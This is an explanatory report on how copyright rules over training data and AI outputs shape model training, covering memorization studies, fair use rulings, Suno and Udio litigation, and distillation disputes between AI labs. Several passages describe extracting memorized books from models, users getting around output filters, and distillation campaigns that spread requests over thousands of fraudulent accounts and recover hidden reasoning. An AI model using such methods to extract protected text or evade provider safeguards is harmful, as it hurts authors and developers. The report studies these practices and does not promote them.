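# How ownership of AI outputs and training data shapes the way developers train models

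## How ownership rules reach the training process

To train a generative AI model, a developer collects books, web pages, code, images or recordings as training data, then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numerical parameters, until the model predicts that data well. The text, code, images or music that the finished model produces for users is its output. Much of the training data belongs to somebody, and authors, newspapers, music publishers and artists have sued developers who used their work without asking. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) puts the number of pending suits at more than one hundred.

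The law in these disputes is mostly copyright, which gives an author the exclusive right, for a limited time, to reproduce a work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and adapt it. Copyright protects expression but not ideas, facts or style. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) includes a passage that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*. Anyone who knows the book will recognise the imitation, but under current doctrine the passage would typically not infringe copyright, because it copies no protected sentence.

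People often confuse two ownership questions in these disputes: who owns the works a model learns from, and who, if anyone, owns what the model produces. A single output can raise both. For example, a generated song may copy a composer's melody, and the rest of the song may belong to nobody. Ownership of training data mostly affects the cost and legal risk of training. Ownership of outputs affects the model's value, since customers may pay less for text or music that competitors can freely copy. The economists Yang and Zhang find, in an economic model summarised by Liang and Lu, that the two rules jointly affect how much new work people create and how much firms invest in AI models. In their analysis, letting developers train freely can help when training data are plentiful but backfires when new human work is scarce.

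### One book, from download to chat window

*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is a useful example because researchers have traced it through a real model. The book is in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated by torrent, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on that collection.

The first decision the law can affect is where the developer gets its text. The developer could license a book, buy a copy and scan it, or download a file that someone else put online. Each option involves making copies, usually several. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) lists the downloads, transfers between storage systems, conversions to new formats and filtered subsets, and concludes that these steps "clearly implicate the right of reproduction".

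During training, software splits the book into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives each actual next token a higher probability. The model learns only general patterns of language from most text, but it memorizes some passages. Lawyers and computer scientists now commonly start from the definition of memorization in *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), under which a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece.

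Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, turned this into a measurement. They slid a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. At every stop they gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(\text{token}_t \mid \text{tokens } 1 \text{ to } t-1)$$

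If the model gave each of the fifty correct tokens a 90% chance, *p* would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extractable when *p* reached 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. Models almost never reach that average on text they have not memorized.

In a study of 200 books and 14 open-weight models, most models had not memorized most books, either in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B, however, had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. When the researchers prompted it with the first few words of *Harry Potter* and always chose the most likely next token, it produced the entire novel almost word for word. Copyright claims concern particular books, so an average rate of memorization is a poor guide to any one author's claim. The test also counts only exact matches, so it misses copies that differ by a comma.

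How much a model memorizes depends partly on the developer's choices, even if the developer makes them without considering memorization. The Copyright Office names as factors the number of parameters, duplicate copies in the training data, repeated training on the same example, and how unusual the example is.

Finally, a user types a request, and the model may output a passage it memorized. This is called regurgitation, and researchers call it extraction when the user set out to obtain the passage. Whether it happens depends partly on the system around the model. In commercial products such as ChatGPT or Claude, that system can refuse a prompt or check a draft answer against protected works before the user sees it. This check is called an output filter, and the third decision is what to filter. Record companies and music publishers have fought over that decision. A filter doesn't change the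 weights, so a product can block a chapter that its model still stores. A developer that publishes the weights gives up the filter, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

### What a court can do about each decision

A developer that copied without permission can still win in the United States by showing fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors together:

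1. The purpose and character of the use. Copying that serves a new purpose ("transformative" use) fares better, and commercial copying fares worse. The Copyright Office also considers at this point whether the developer had lawful access to the work.
2. The nature of the work. A novel gets stronger protection than a factual report.
3. The amount copied. Training normally takes whole works. The Office, as the Authors Guild's *US Copyright Office AI Report Part 3* relates, finds this "less clearly justified" than the copying behind Google Books, but it counts effective barriers between the public and the copied text in the developer's favour.
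4. The effect on the market for the work, including lost sales and lost licence fees. The Office would add dilution, meaning a flood of competing AI output, which is more contentious.

Under the third fair use factor, adding a filter to a model's output can help to excuse the developer's copying of a book years earlier.

Nobody can predict fair use rulings with much confidence. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two 2025 rulings on very similar facts, in which Anthropic and Meta had each trained on books from pirate sites. In Anthropic's case, Judge William Alsup treated training and keeping a pirated library as separate acts, and found that the training was fair use but the library was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). The judge in Meta's case ruled for Meta, but stressed that better evidence from the plaintiffs could have reversed the result. In September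 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the fair use defence of a start-up that had used a rival's legal summaries to train a competing search tool (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, 2026). That tool generated no text of its own, so whether the ruling applies to chatbots is open to argument.

If a fair use defence fails, the copyright owner may choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The U.S. Code (2025) sets these at $750 to $30,000 per work and lets a court award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Sprigman (2022) notes that the award can be as low as $200 per work if the infringer was innocent. According to the official notes to the statute on GovInfo, a single infringer owes one award per work, however many times it copied that work. A developer that copies 200,000 novels therefore faces up to 200,000 awards,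 which would total $150 million at the ordinary minimum and $30 billion at the wilful maximum if every owner qualifies and sues. This potential liability was behind Anthropic's later agreement to pay $1.5 billion over its pirated books.

A developer's liability also depends on who did the copying. Direct liability covers the developer's own copying, including gathering data and training on it. Secondary liability covers copying by others, such as users. The Supreme Court narrowed one main form of secondary liability in March 2026, when it held that the internet provider Cox was not liable for its subscribers' music piracy. Under this form, a company is now liable for its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed on the result, but two did not join the majority's reasoning, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications,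 Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The main consequence is that knowing about infringement is not enough to make a company liable, according to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, which also sees possible implications for generative AI.

If courts decided that the user who asks for a passage is the one who copies it, developers would have much less legal reason to filter outputs. But an AI company is not much like Cox, which only carried other people's files. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a book contains the book and is itself a copy under copyright law, and that a prompt cannot extract what training never put in. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will find a copy in the model only where the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented Anthropic, Meta and other defendants in these cases, though he had no clients when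 the article appeared.) *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) is more favorable to developers and would judge harm only at the output.

The second decision depends on this disagreement over whether the model itself is a copy. If it is, an infringement exists before anyone uses the model, each download of the weights creates another, and a court could order the model destroyed, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs. If only outputs can infringe, a developer can leave memorized works in the model and rely on a filter to keep them out of its outputs.

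### The developer's choice as a sum

A simple formula shows how these rules reach an engineer's decision. A practice is worth

$$V - C - p \times L$$

where *V* is the value the practice adds to the model, *C* is its cost, *p* is now the probability that a court holds the developer liable, and *L* is the size of that liability.

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 books that would add $500,000 of value however it gets them. All the numbers in this example are invented, except the two statutory amounts. Downloading the books from a pirate site costs $1,000 and carries a 10% chance of liability. Buying and scanning them costs $40,000 and is assumed to carry no legal risk. The net value of buying is therefore $460,000 under any damages rule, while the expected net value of downloading depends on the rule.

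| Rule for damages | Liability for 1,000 books | Worth of downloading | Worth of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss only, at $20 a book | $20,000 | $497,000 | $460,000 |
| Statutory minimum, $750 a book | $750,000 | $424,000 | $460,000 |
| Wilful maximum, $150,000 a book | $150,000,000 | −$14,501,000 | $460,000 |

A developer saves money by pirating books under the first rule, but under the second it would buy them whenever the probability of liability exceeded 5.2%. With the maximum damages for wilful infringement, a probability of about one in 3,800 would be enough.

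Dai and colleagues point out that a doctrine so dependent on the facts of each case gives both sides little guidance in advance, so in practice nobody knows *p*. A developer can lower *p* either by behaving better or by making its behaviour harder to discover. Deleting the list of sources does not help authors, but it may substantially reduce the expected cost of a lawsuit. Heavy damages therefore push developers towards both lawful data and secrecy, and which effect is stronger will depend on what courts and regulators can find out.

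### Four tests of safer practice

A developer can reduce its legal risk without making anything safer, so "safer" needs a definition that does not depend on who wins in court. Four tests of safety suit the decisions that ownership rules can influence.

The first step is to record provenance, meaning where each part of the training data came from and on what terms. Without a good record, a developer may not know what it trained on, which makes it hard to find and remove a source that turns out to be stolen, private or corrupt.

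The next test is whether models memorize less text verbatim, and the window method that Cooper and colleagues used on *Harry Potter* is one way to measure this. Training that memorizes less protects personal data as well as authors' work, because a model can store a stranger's home address or medical history by the same mechanism that stores a chapter of a novel.

Another test is whether a system avoids producing what its developer says it will not produce, such as the full text of a protected song, both in ordinary use and when users try to get around the limits. The Copyright Office warns that no current guardrail is infallible, so passing this test is a matter of degree.

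The remaining test is openness to outside scrutiny, meaning that people with no stake in the company can check its claims about the other three. Otherwise, outsiders have only the developer's word about provenance and memorization.

A practice can pass one of these and fail another. A filter may keep outputs within limits without reducing the memorized text in the weights. Publishing the weights lets any researcher measure memorization but removes the developer's control over outputs. The Copyright Office cites a count of more than 6 million downloads of one version of Llama 3 in a month.

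None of the four is a measure of dangerous capability. A developer could license every book, keep perfect records, train a model that memorizes almost nothing and admit every auditor who asked, and the model could still help an attacker break into a hospital's network.

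## Who owns an AI system's output (Thaler v. Perlmutter, Suno and Udio)

In the United States, a work has copyright only if a human being created it. Computer scientist Stephen Thaler's case was an unusually clear test of how that rule applies to AI. In 2019 he applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture generated by his own system, the Creativity Machine. According to *Cert Denied But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, an account of the case by the law firm Sterne Kessler, he described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine" and listed the machine as its sole author and himself only as the owner.

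The Copyright Office refused Thaler's application, and a federal trial court upheld the refusal in 2023. In 2025 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit unanimously agreed, concluding that the machine "cannot be the recognized author of a copyrighted work" (quoted in Elmahjub, 2025, *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*). The Copyright Act doesn't define "author" (Knobbe Martens, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*), but the court held that the Act requires a human author.

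Because Thaler disclaimed any creative part in the picture, the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. In his petition to the Supreme Court, he came closer to that question by asking about works made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (quoted in the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*, a page from his side of the dispute). That wording could cover many images and songs that people make by typing a request. The Court denied the petition without comment on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The denial leaves the D.C. Circuit's decision standing but does not endorse it, and courts in other circuits remain free to disagree.

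### How much a person has to do

Unlike Thaler, most people who use AI revise their prompts until they get a result they accept, and perhaps then edit it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), written after the Office received more than 10,000 public comments, addresses these cases. According to Elmahjub, the Office's position is that prompting alone does not give a person enough control over the result to be its author.

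The Office had already applied that view to a graphic novel, *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose author had made the pictures with the image generator Midjourney. In 2023 it cancelled part of the registration. The author kept copyright in her text and her arrangement of the pages, but not in the individual pictures. The Office then refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that Jason Allen had made with Midjourney through more than 600 rounds of prompting.

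Six hundred prompts are not enough for copyright because a prompt is mostly idea, which copyright does not cover. Someone who asks for a seascape in the style of Turner has not decided where the horizon goes or what colour the foam is. The model determines these details, and they will differ the next time it receives the same words. Elmahjub compares the prompt to the starting condition of a random process, and argues that this breaks the causal link between the person's intention and the output. He concludes that raw output should belong to the public, while a person's own additions may deserve protection.

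Allen sued the Copyright Office in federal court in Colorado and, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, likened his use of Midjourney to a photographer's use of a camera. The comparison has merit. A street photographer does not control the crowd and may keep one frame out of 600, but still owns the copyright in that frame, so neither chance nor selection can disqualify Allen. However, the photographer also chose where to stand, when to press the shutter and how to frame the scene, and those choices show directly in the picture. It is unclear whether a long series of prompts amounts to choices of that sort, and the D.C. Circuit did not decide the question.

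In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January, the government asked the Colorado court to rule in its favour. Law360's page on the case showed no ruling as of June.

Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". This could naturally be read to mean either the user who wrote the prompt or the company that built and ran the system. Elmahjub reports that the UK Intellectual Property Office was unsure whether the provision covers modern generative AI and had left it unchanged pending further review. For now, the same generated song might have an owner in the UK but not in the US.

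### What a provider's terms can give the user

AI companies fill this gap with contracts. Their terms commonly state that customers, or at least paying customers, own what they generate or may use it commercially. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors terms of use, counts such clauses on 257 platforms. Many providers attach conditions, including a ban on using the output to train a rival model.

A company can transfer only the rights that it has. If nobody holds copyright in a generated song, a clause transferring ownership of it gives the user no rights against third parties. The user still gets the provider's promise not to claim the song and permission to sell it. But if someone else copies the song from a streaming service, the user cannot sue for copyright infringement and has no contract with the copier to enforce. The user is in a better position if they wrote the lyrics, because those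 have a human author.

Suno, whose models generate complete songs from written descriptions, shows how loosely such terms can follow the law. In November 2025 the company told paying users on its website, "you own the songs". By December, according to Neon Music, the wording had changed to "Suno is ultimately responsible for the output itself, though you help guide it". Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership* reports that paying users now "may be granted commercial use rights", which let them earn money from their songs without giving Suno a share. Songs made on the free plan are for non-commercial use only, and subscribing later does not normally change that.

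Accounts of the change conflict. In August 2026, ConductAtlas still described paying subscribers as owners of their songs, and *They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, from PCAM, a composers' trade body hostile to Suno, refers to 2026 terms that "attempt to assign ownership" of outputs. Perhaps Suno softened the explanation on its website but kept an ownership clause in the contract. The difference is small for an American subscriber who typed a prompt and kept the result, because in the Copyright Office's view there was never a copyright to own.

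### What the record companies obtained

In June 2024, the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Boston and its competitor Udio in New York, accusing both of training on their recordings without permission. The settlements changed what users could do with the songs they generated and what Suno and Udio would train on, even though the cases were not about who owned those songs.

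Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner in November. Both deals let artists choose whether to license their work for a new subscription service due in 2026, according to *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Udio also suspended downloads and began turning itself into what AI Musicpreneur's *RIAA Udio copyright case* calls a "walled garden", where people can make songs but cannot take them out. As part of the Universal deal, Udio ended user ownership of outputs, according to Sacra's investor research piece *Suno Leads on Commercial Ownership*.

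Suno settled with Warner in November 2025 on easier terms, promising new, licensed models in 2026. Complete Music Update's *Suno picks up Songkick as part of AI licensing deal* reports that downloading a song would require a paid account. Suno later capped the number of downloads per month. It also agreed to retire all its earlier models (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). That last term is the most expensive for a developer, which must abandon the models it has trained and pay to train new ones.

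Neither company has settled with everyone. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, and Sony is still suing Udio. When a judge stopped Sony from adding more than 30,000 recordings to its case against Udio, the label filed another suit (Music Business Worldwide, *Sony Music sues Udio again*). The same thing happened in Boston, where Universal and Sony labels filed a second suit against Suno (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) lists several claims by others, and Chen's *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (2026) reports newer ones.

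| Claimant | Defendant | Filed | What the claim concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony | Suno | June 2024 | Training on 560 listed recordings |
| Universal and Sony | Suno | September 2026 | A further 60,202 recordings |
| Koda, a Danish music rights society | Suno | November 2025 | Copyright, in Copenhagen |
| Round Hill Music, a publisher | Suno and the data-scraping firm Bright Data | August 2026 | Damages that could exceed $1 billion |
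| Jason Isbell and three other artists | Suno | September 2026 | Commercial use of names and likenesses |
| SOCAN, a Canadian music rights society | Suno | September 2026 | Copyright, in Canada's Federal Court |
| Owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's tracks | Suno | Reported November 2026 | Copyright |
| Sony | Udio | June 2024 | Training on its recordings |
| Sony | Udio | July 2026 | A further 30,117 recordings |

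Suno has also lost a case in Munich, where a court ruled on 31 July 2026 for GEMA, the German music rights society.

US statutory damages are awarded per work, so the number of recordings in a suit affects how much Suno could owe. Complete Music Update (2026) calculates that, at the maximum rate for wilful infringement, Suno could owe up to $84 million for 560 recordings and more than $9.1 billion for the 61,026 that the labels had asked to include. Suno's latest funding round valued the company at $5.4 billion, according to KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*. At the ordinary minimum rate, damages for the 60,202 recordings in the newer suit would be about $45 million.

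Suno and Udio both admit that they trained on audio from YouTube, and both plead fair use. The labels have therefore added a claim under Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which forbids breaking technical locks that protect copyrighted works. They argue that the companies did this by downloading songs from YouTube. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the judge in New York let Sony's version of the claim go forward against Udio. Because the claim concerns how the companies got the recordings, it might survive a ruling that training on them was fair use.

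No fair use ruling is close in Boston. Suno has asked the judge to pause the newer case until he decides fair use in the older one, and the parties have until 22 June 2027 to file motions on that question, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

### What changed in Suno's training

Suno released its v6 family of models on 9 September 2026 and retired the old ones the same day. Jack Brody, its chief product officer, told Music Business Worldwide that the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from before, with none from Universal or Sony. The training data combined recordings licensed from partners with data from Suno's users. The named partners are Warner, BMG (a publisher and label) and the distributor Believe, although Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) indicates that music from Believe's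 artists was only then being added.

Suno generates two versions of a song for every request and records which one the user prefers. It says the user data in v6 consists of these preferences, not audio that people uploaded. Brody also credited what his team had learned from earlier models.

Nine days later Universal and Sony filed their newer suit. They call v6 the "fruit of the poisonous tree", a legal term for evidence that police found through an illegal search. *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains their reasoning. They argue that Suno built the old models by copying recordings on a huge scale, that users' interactions with those models were then used to train v6, and that training a new model on an infringing model's output launders the infringement without removing it. A Suno spokesperson replied that v6 learned from licensed content, community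 interaction and the team's accumulated experience, and that it is not meant to imitate other people's work.

Outsiders cannot check how Suno used listeners' preferences to train v6. Each preference is a judgement about two songs that an old model generated. If v6 learned only what listeners like, for example a chorus that arrives within forty seconds, then very little of anyone's recordings reached it. If Suno trained v6 on the preferred songs themselves, then v6 learned from audio produced by models that had learned from the labels' recordings. Suno's statement excludes audio that users uploaded, but it does not plainly exclude audio that Suno generated.

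Even if the songs themselves did go into the training data, ordinary copyright law would ask whether a v6 song is substantially similar to a protected recording, and most will not be. Liang and Lu propose a stricter test, under which an output infringes a work if the model could not have produced the output without that work in its training data. But one of the paper's own results shows how a developer could avoid infringing under this test. Suppose a single recording in a catalogue has an unusual rhythm, and an old model learns to produce songs with that rhythm. Under the test, those songs infringe. If the developer adds one of them to the next model's training data, that model can produce the rhythm even without the original recording, because the generated song supplies it. Songs with that rhythm no longer depend on any single work, so they no longer infringe. Liang and Lu prove that adding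 an infringing output to the training data always enlarges the set of permitted outputs. The test would therefore catch laundering only if courts traced dependence back through every earlier model, which would require records of what each one was trained on.

### Two rules in one model

The music dispute involves ownership of both training data and AI output, as does Yang and Zhang's economic model. The model's two policy settings are how freely developers may train on existing works without paying and how far the law protects AI output. Liang and Lu describe the model as dynamic because today's rules affect how much work people create tomorrow, and that work becomes future training data.

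Free training backfires only when new human work is scarce. In a hypothetical example, musicians will record 100,000 new songs next year if AI firms pay $20 for each song they train on, but only 50,000 if the firms pay nothing. A firm that pays must pay for old songs too.

| | Plentiful data | Scarce data |
|---|---|---|
| Existing songs | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Firm's bill if it pays for everything | $22,000,000 | $2,400,000 |
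| Share of the training set lost if it pays nothing | 4.5% | 42% |
| Firm's cost for each extra song that payment brings | $440 | $48 |

If the firm already has a million songs, paying for training is expensive and improves its model little, and the expense might deter it from building the model at all. If it has 20,000, it would lose almost half of its future data by training for free. The fees go to musicians, so they are not a loss to society in the way that a missing song is. Real musicians also earn most of their money elsewhere, and nobody knows how strongly they would respond to a training fee, so the result is only as reliable as the guess about that response.

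The rule on outputs also affects both firms and musicians. Customers will probably pay more for generated songs they can own, which gives firms more reason to improve their models. But as long as generated music has no copyright, a film studio that needs exclusive rights to its soundtrack has a reason to hire a composer, whose work is new training data. Stronger protection for outputs could therefore raise investment in models while shrinking the supply of human music that later models would learn from. The net effect depends on which response is larger, and also on whether training counts as fair use, since a composer who receives training fees loses less when studios stop hiring.

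Recorded music looks like a case where training data are plentiful, with a century of recordings available, and it is also unusually easy to license. Liang and Lu contrast Yang and Zhang's work with a model by the economist Gans, in which copyright clearly helps when a developer trains on identifiable works whose owners it can negotiate with, but has uncertain effects when the data come from the whole web. A few companies control much of the commercially valuable music catalogue, so Suno could reach Warner with one contract, while no comparable contract would reach the owners of a billion web pages.

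### Whether output ownership changed the training

The timing makes it less likely that the human-author rule changed how Suno trains. The Copyright Office denied protection to prompted images in 2023, but Suno was still telling subscribers that they owned their songs in November 2025. It changed that wording within weeks of settling a lawsuit with Warner over training data. Udio's users also lost ownership of their outputs in a deal that settled a claim over recordings. At both companies, disputes over the ownership of training data changed the terms on outputs.

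Training did change, and at Suno the Warner settlement explains the change much better than any court ruling. Damages gave Suno little reason to retrain, because retraining would not reduce its liability for copies already made. Suno would surely have released a new model in 2026 anyway, but the contract explains why that model had to be licensed and why the old ones had to be retired.

The licences' contribution to v6 is harder to judge. Brody said it was wrong to think of the partnerships as a way of "acquiring the data to train our models", and described them as a route to new products. The remark is odd because the company had just advertised a licensed model, and it suggests that the recordings may have mattered less to v6 than permission to keep operating did. He did not say what share of the training data came from partners.

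Control of outputs, as distinct from legal ownership of them, did affect what Suno and Udio could train on. Record companies worry that generated songs will compete with their recordings, so they asked for download limits and, at Udio, a closed service in return for opening their catalogues for training. Copyright could not have given them those limits directly, because their rights do not cover a new song that copies no protected recording.

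The training is somewhat safer as a result, mainly because Suno can now name the owner and the terms for part of the v6 data. Nobody outside the company has published a measurement of how much v6 memorizes. Most of what the public knows about the old training data came from the lawsuits that Suno has not settled. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit* reports that the pretrial exchange of evidence showed Suno had trained on millions of the two labels' recordings. Suno also admitted in a court filing that it had used a downloading tool on YouTube. Because Suno retired the old models, the public can no longer test them for memorized songs. Suno has told the court that it is preserving relevant data, and if that includes the old models, the labels' experts can still test them. The first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027.

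## Training on a rival's outputs (the distillation dispute)

The rule that leaves a Suno subscriber without copyright in a prompted song also makes it harder for AI developers to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs. If a competitor trains its own model on a million of a chatbot's answers, the chatbot's developer probably has no copyright in those answers to enforce. Developers have instead relied on contracts, account bans and secrecy, and in 2026 they also turned to the US government.

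In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic describes it as a legitimate method that AI laboratories routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about laboratories that distill other developers' models.

### How a student learns from a teacher

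A distiller usually starts with a model that has already learned language from ordinary training data. It writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as thousands of broken programs to repair, and sends them to the teacher. It saves the answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to give the same answers to the same prompts. At each token, training reduces this quantity:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \Pr_{\text{student}}(\text{teacher's token} \mid \text{prompt and answer so far})$$

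The loss falls as the student gives more probability to what the teacher wrote. Someone who runs the teacher can also train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible token. Suppose that after "The patient probably has" the teacher gives 60% to "flu", 30% to "bronchitis" and 10% to "pneumonia". That person can teach the student all three numbers from one example. A customer who receives only text sees one word each time, and would have to ask dozens of times to estimate the three numbers. This is one reason distilling through a chat service takes so many exchanges.

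Recent models also write out their working, known as the chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace is often more useful to a distiller than the answer. For example, a student model learns only one product from a teacher's answer that 17 × 24 is 408. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408, the student gets an example of a method that works for any multiplication.

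A teacher model can also help in other ways. According to Anthropic, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that another Chinese laboratory, Zhipu, had Claude clean up reasoning the laboratory had already collected. So there is no sharp line between distilling a model and using it as a research assistant.

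### Why copyright offers so little

Distillation copies a teacher model's answers, not its weights. To sue for copyright infringement, the teacher's developer must own the copyright in those answers. The developer has no copyright in text the model wrote, because copyright requires a human author. If a user's prompt added enough human expression to earn protection, the copyright would go to the user.

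Even if the developer owned its model's outputs, that would not settle the dispute. The student model mostly learns skills from the teacher, such as how to track down a bug, and copyright does not protect methods. The distiller would also argue fair use, as AI companies do when authors sue them. If a developer convinced a court that distillation infringes copyright, it would strengthen novelists' copyright claims against itself.

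The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS suggests that courts may be harsher on those who copy material to build a direct competitor. But Thomson Reuters sued over summaries written by people, whereas a chatbot's owner would be suing over text the chatbot generated.

Other laws are hard to apply. A company can hardly claim an answer as a trade secret when it sells that answer to anyone with an account, though it has a stronger claim to reasoning it keeps hidden. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, says that federal computer fraud and trade secret laws are probably not enough against large state-backed campaigns.

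### Contracts, bans and hidden reasoning

AI providers can restrict the use of outputs by contract even if they hold no copyright in them. Many providers' terms forbid customers to train a competing model on outputs, and a breach gives the provider grounds to close the account and perhaps to sue. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and such a buyer may have made no promise to Anthropic about those transcripts. Customers who sign up under false names are hard to sue, and a court might be reluctant to enforce a clause that gives a provider copyright-like control over text that copyright law leaves free to use.

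Enforcement is therefore mostly technical, and it is difficult when a company spreads its requests over many accounts. At its peak, by Anthropic's count, the Chinese company Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day for each account, which a simple usage limit would catch. Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory behind the Kimi models, relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests a day for each account, which looks like ordinary customer use.

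Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and near-identical prompts, and tries to trace the accounts to one organisation. It can also demand proof of identity. Bans alone achieve little. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Companies could detect more distillation by sharing information, but antitrust concerns have limited what they share, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

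The other defence is to give customers less to copy. OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and showed users a summary instead. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning too, and says it does so to make stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. It has also restricted how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation that contains reasoning. Some laboratories still recovered reasoning that Anthropic had meant to hide.

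### The accusations

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon afterwards, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent the House of Representatives committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI had also seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees disguising where their requests came from, and employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation.

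Eleven days later Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September report named seven laboratories and gave counts for five.

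| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
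| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | No figure | – |

These counts come from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect. The company says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence and, in DeepSeek's case, traced accounts to particular researchers. The most persuasive detail is that, during its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. MiniMax's millions of repetitive prompts aimed at a few skills make ordinary use an unlikely explanation, though an ordinary customer might also switch that quickly.

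The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the student models learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and some of Moonshot's were its own customers' requests. In the spring, a Just Security contributor who favours sanctions conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory.

By September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of large-scale distillation. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

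The agencies' published account is careless, though they may have good classified evidence. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1. DeepSeek might have used them to train a later version of V3, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone build on them.

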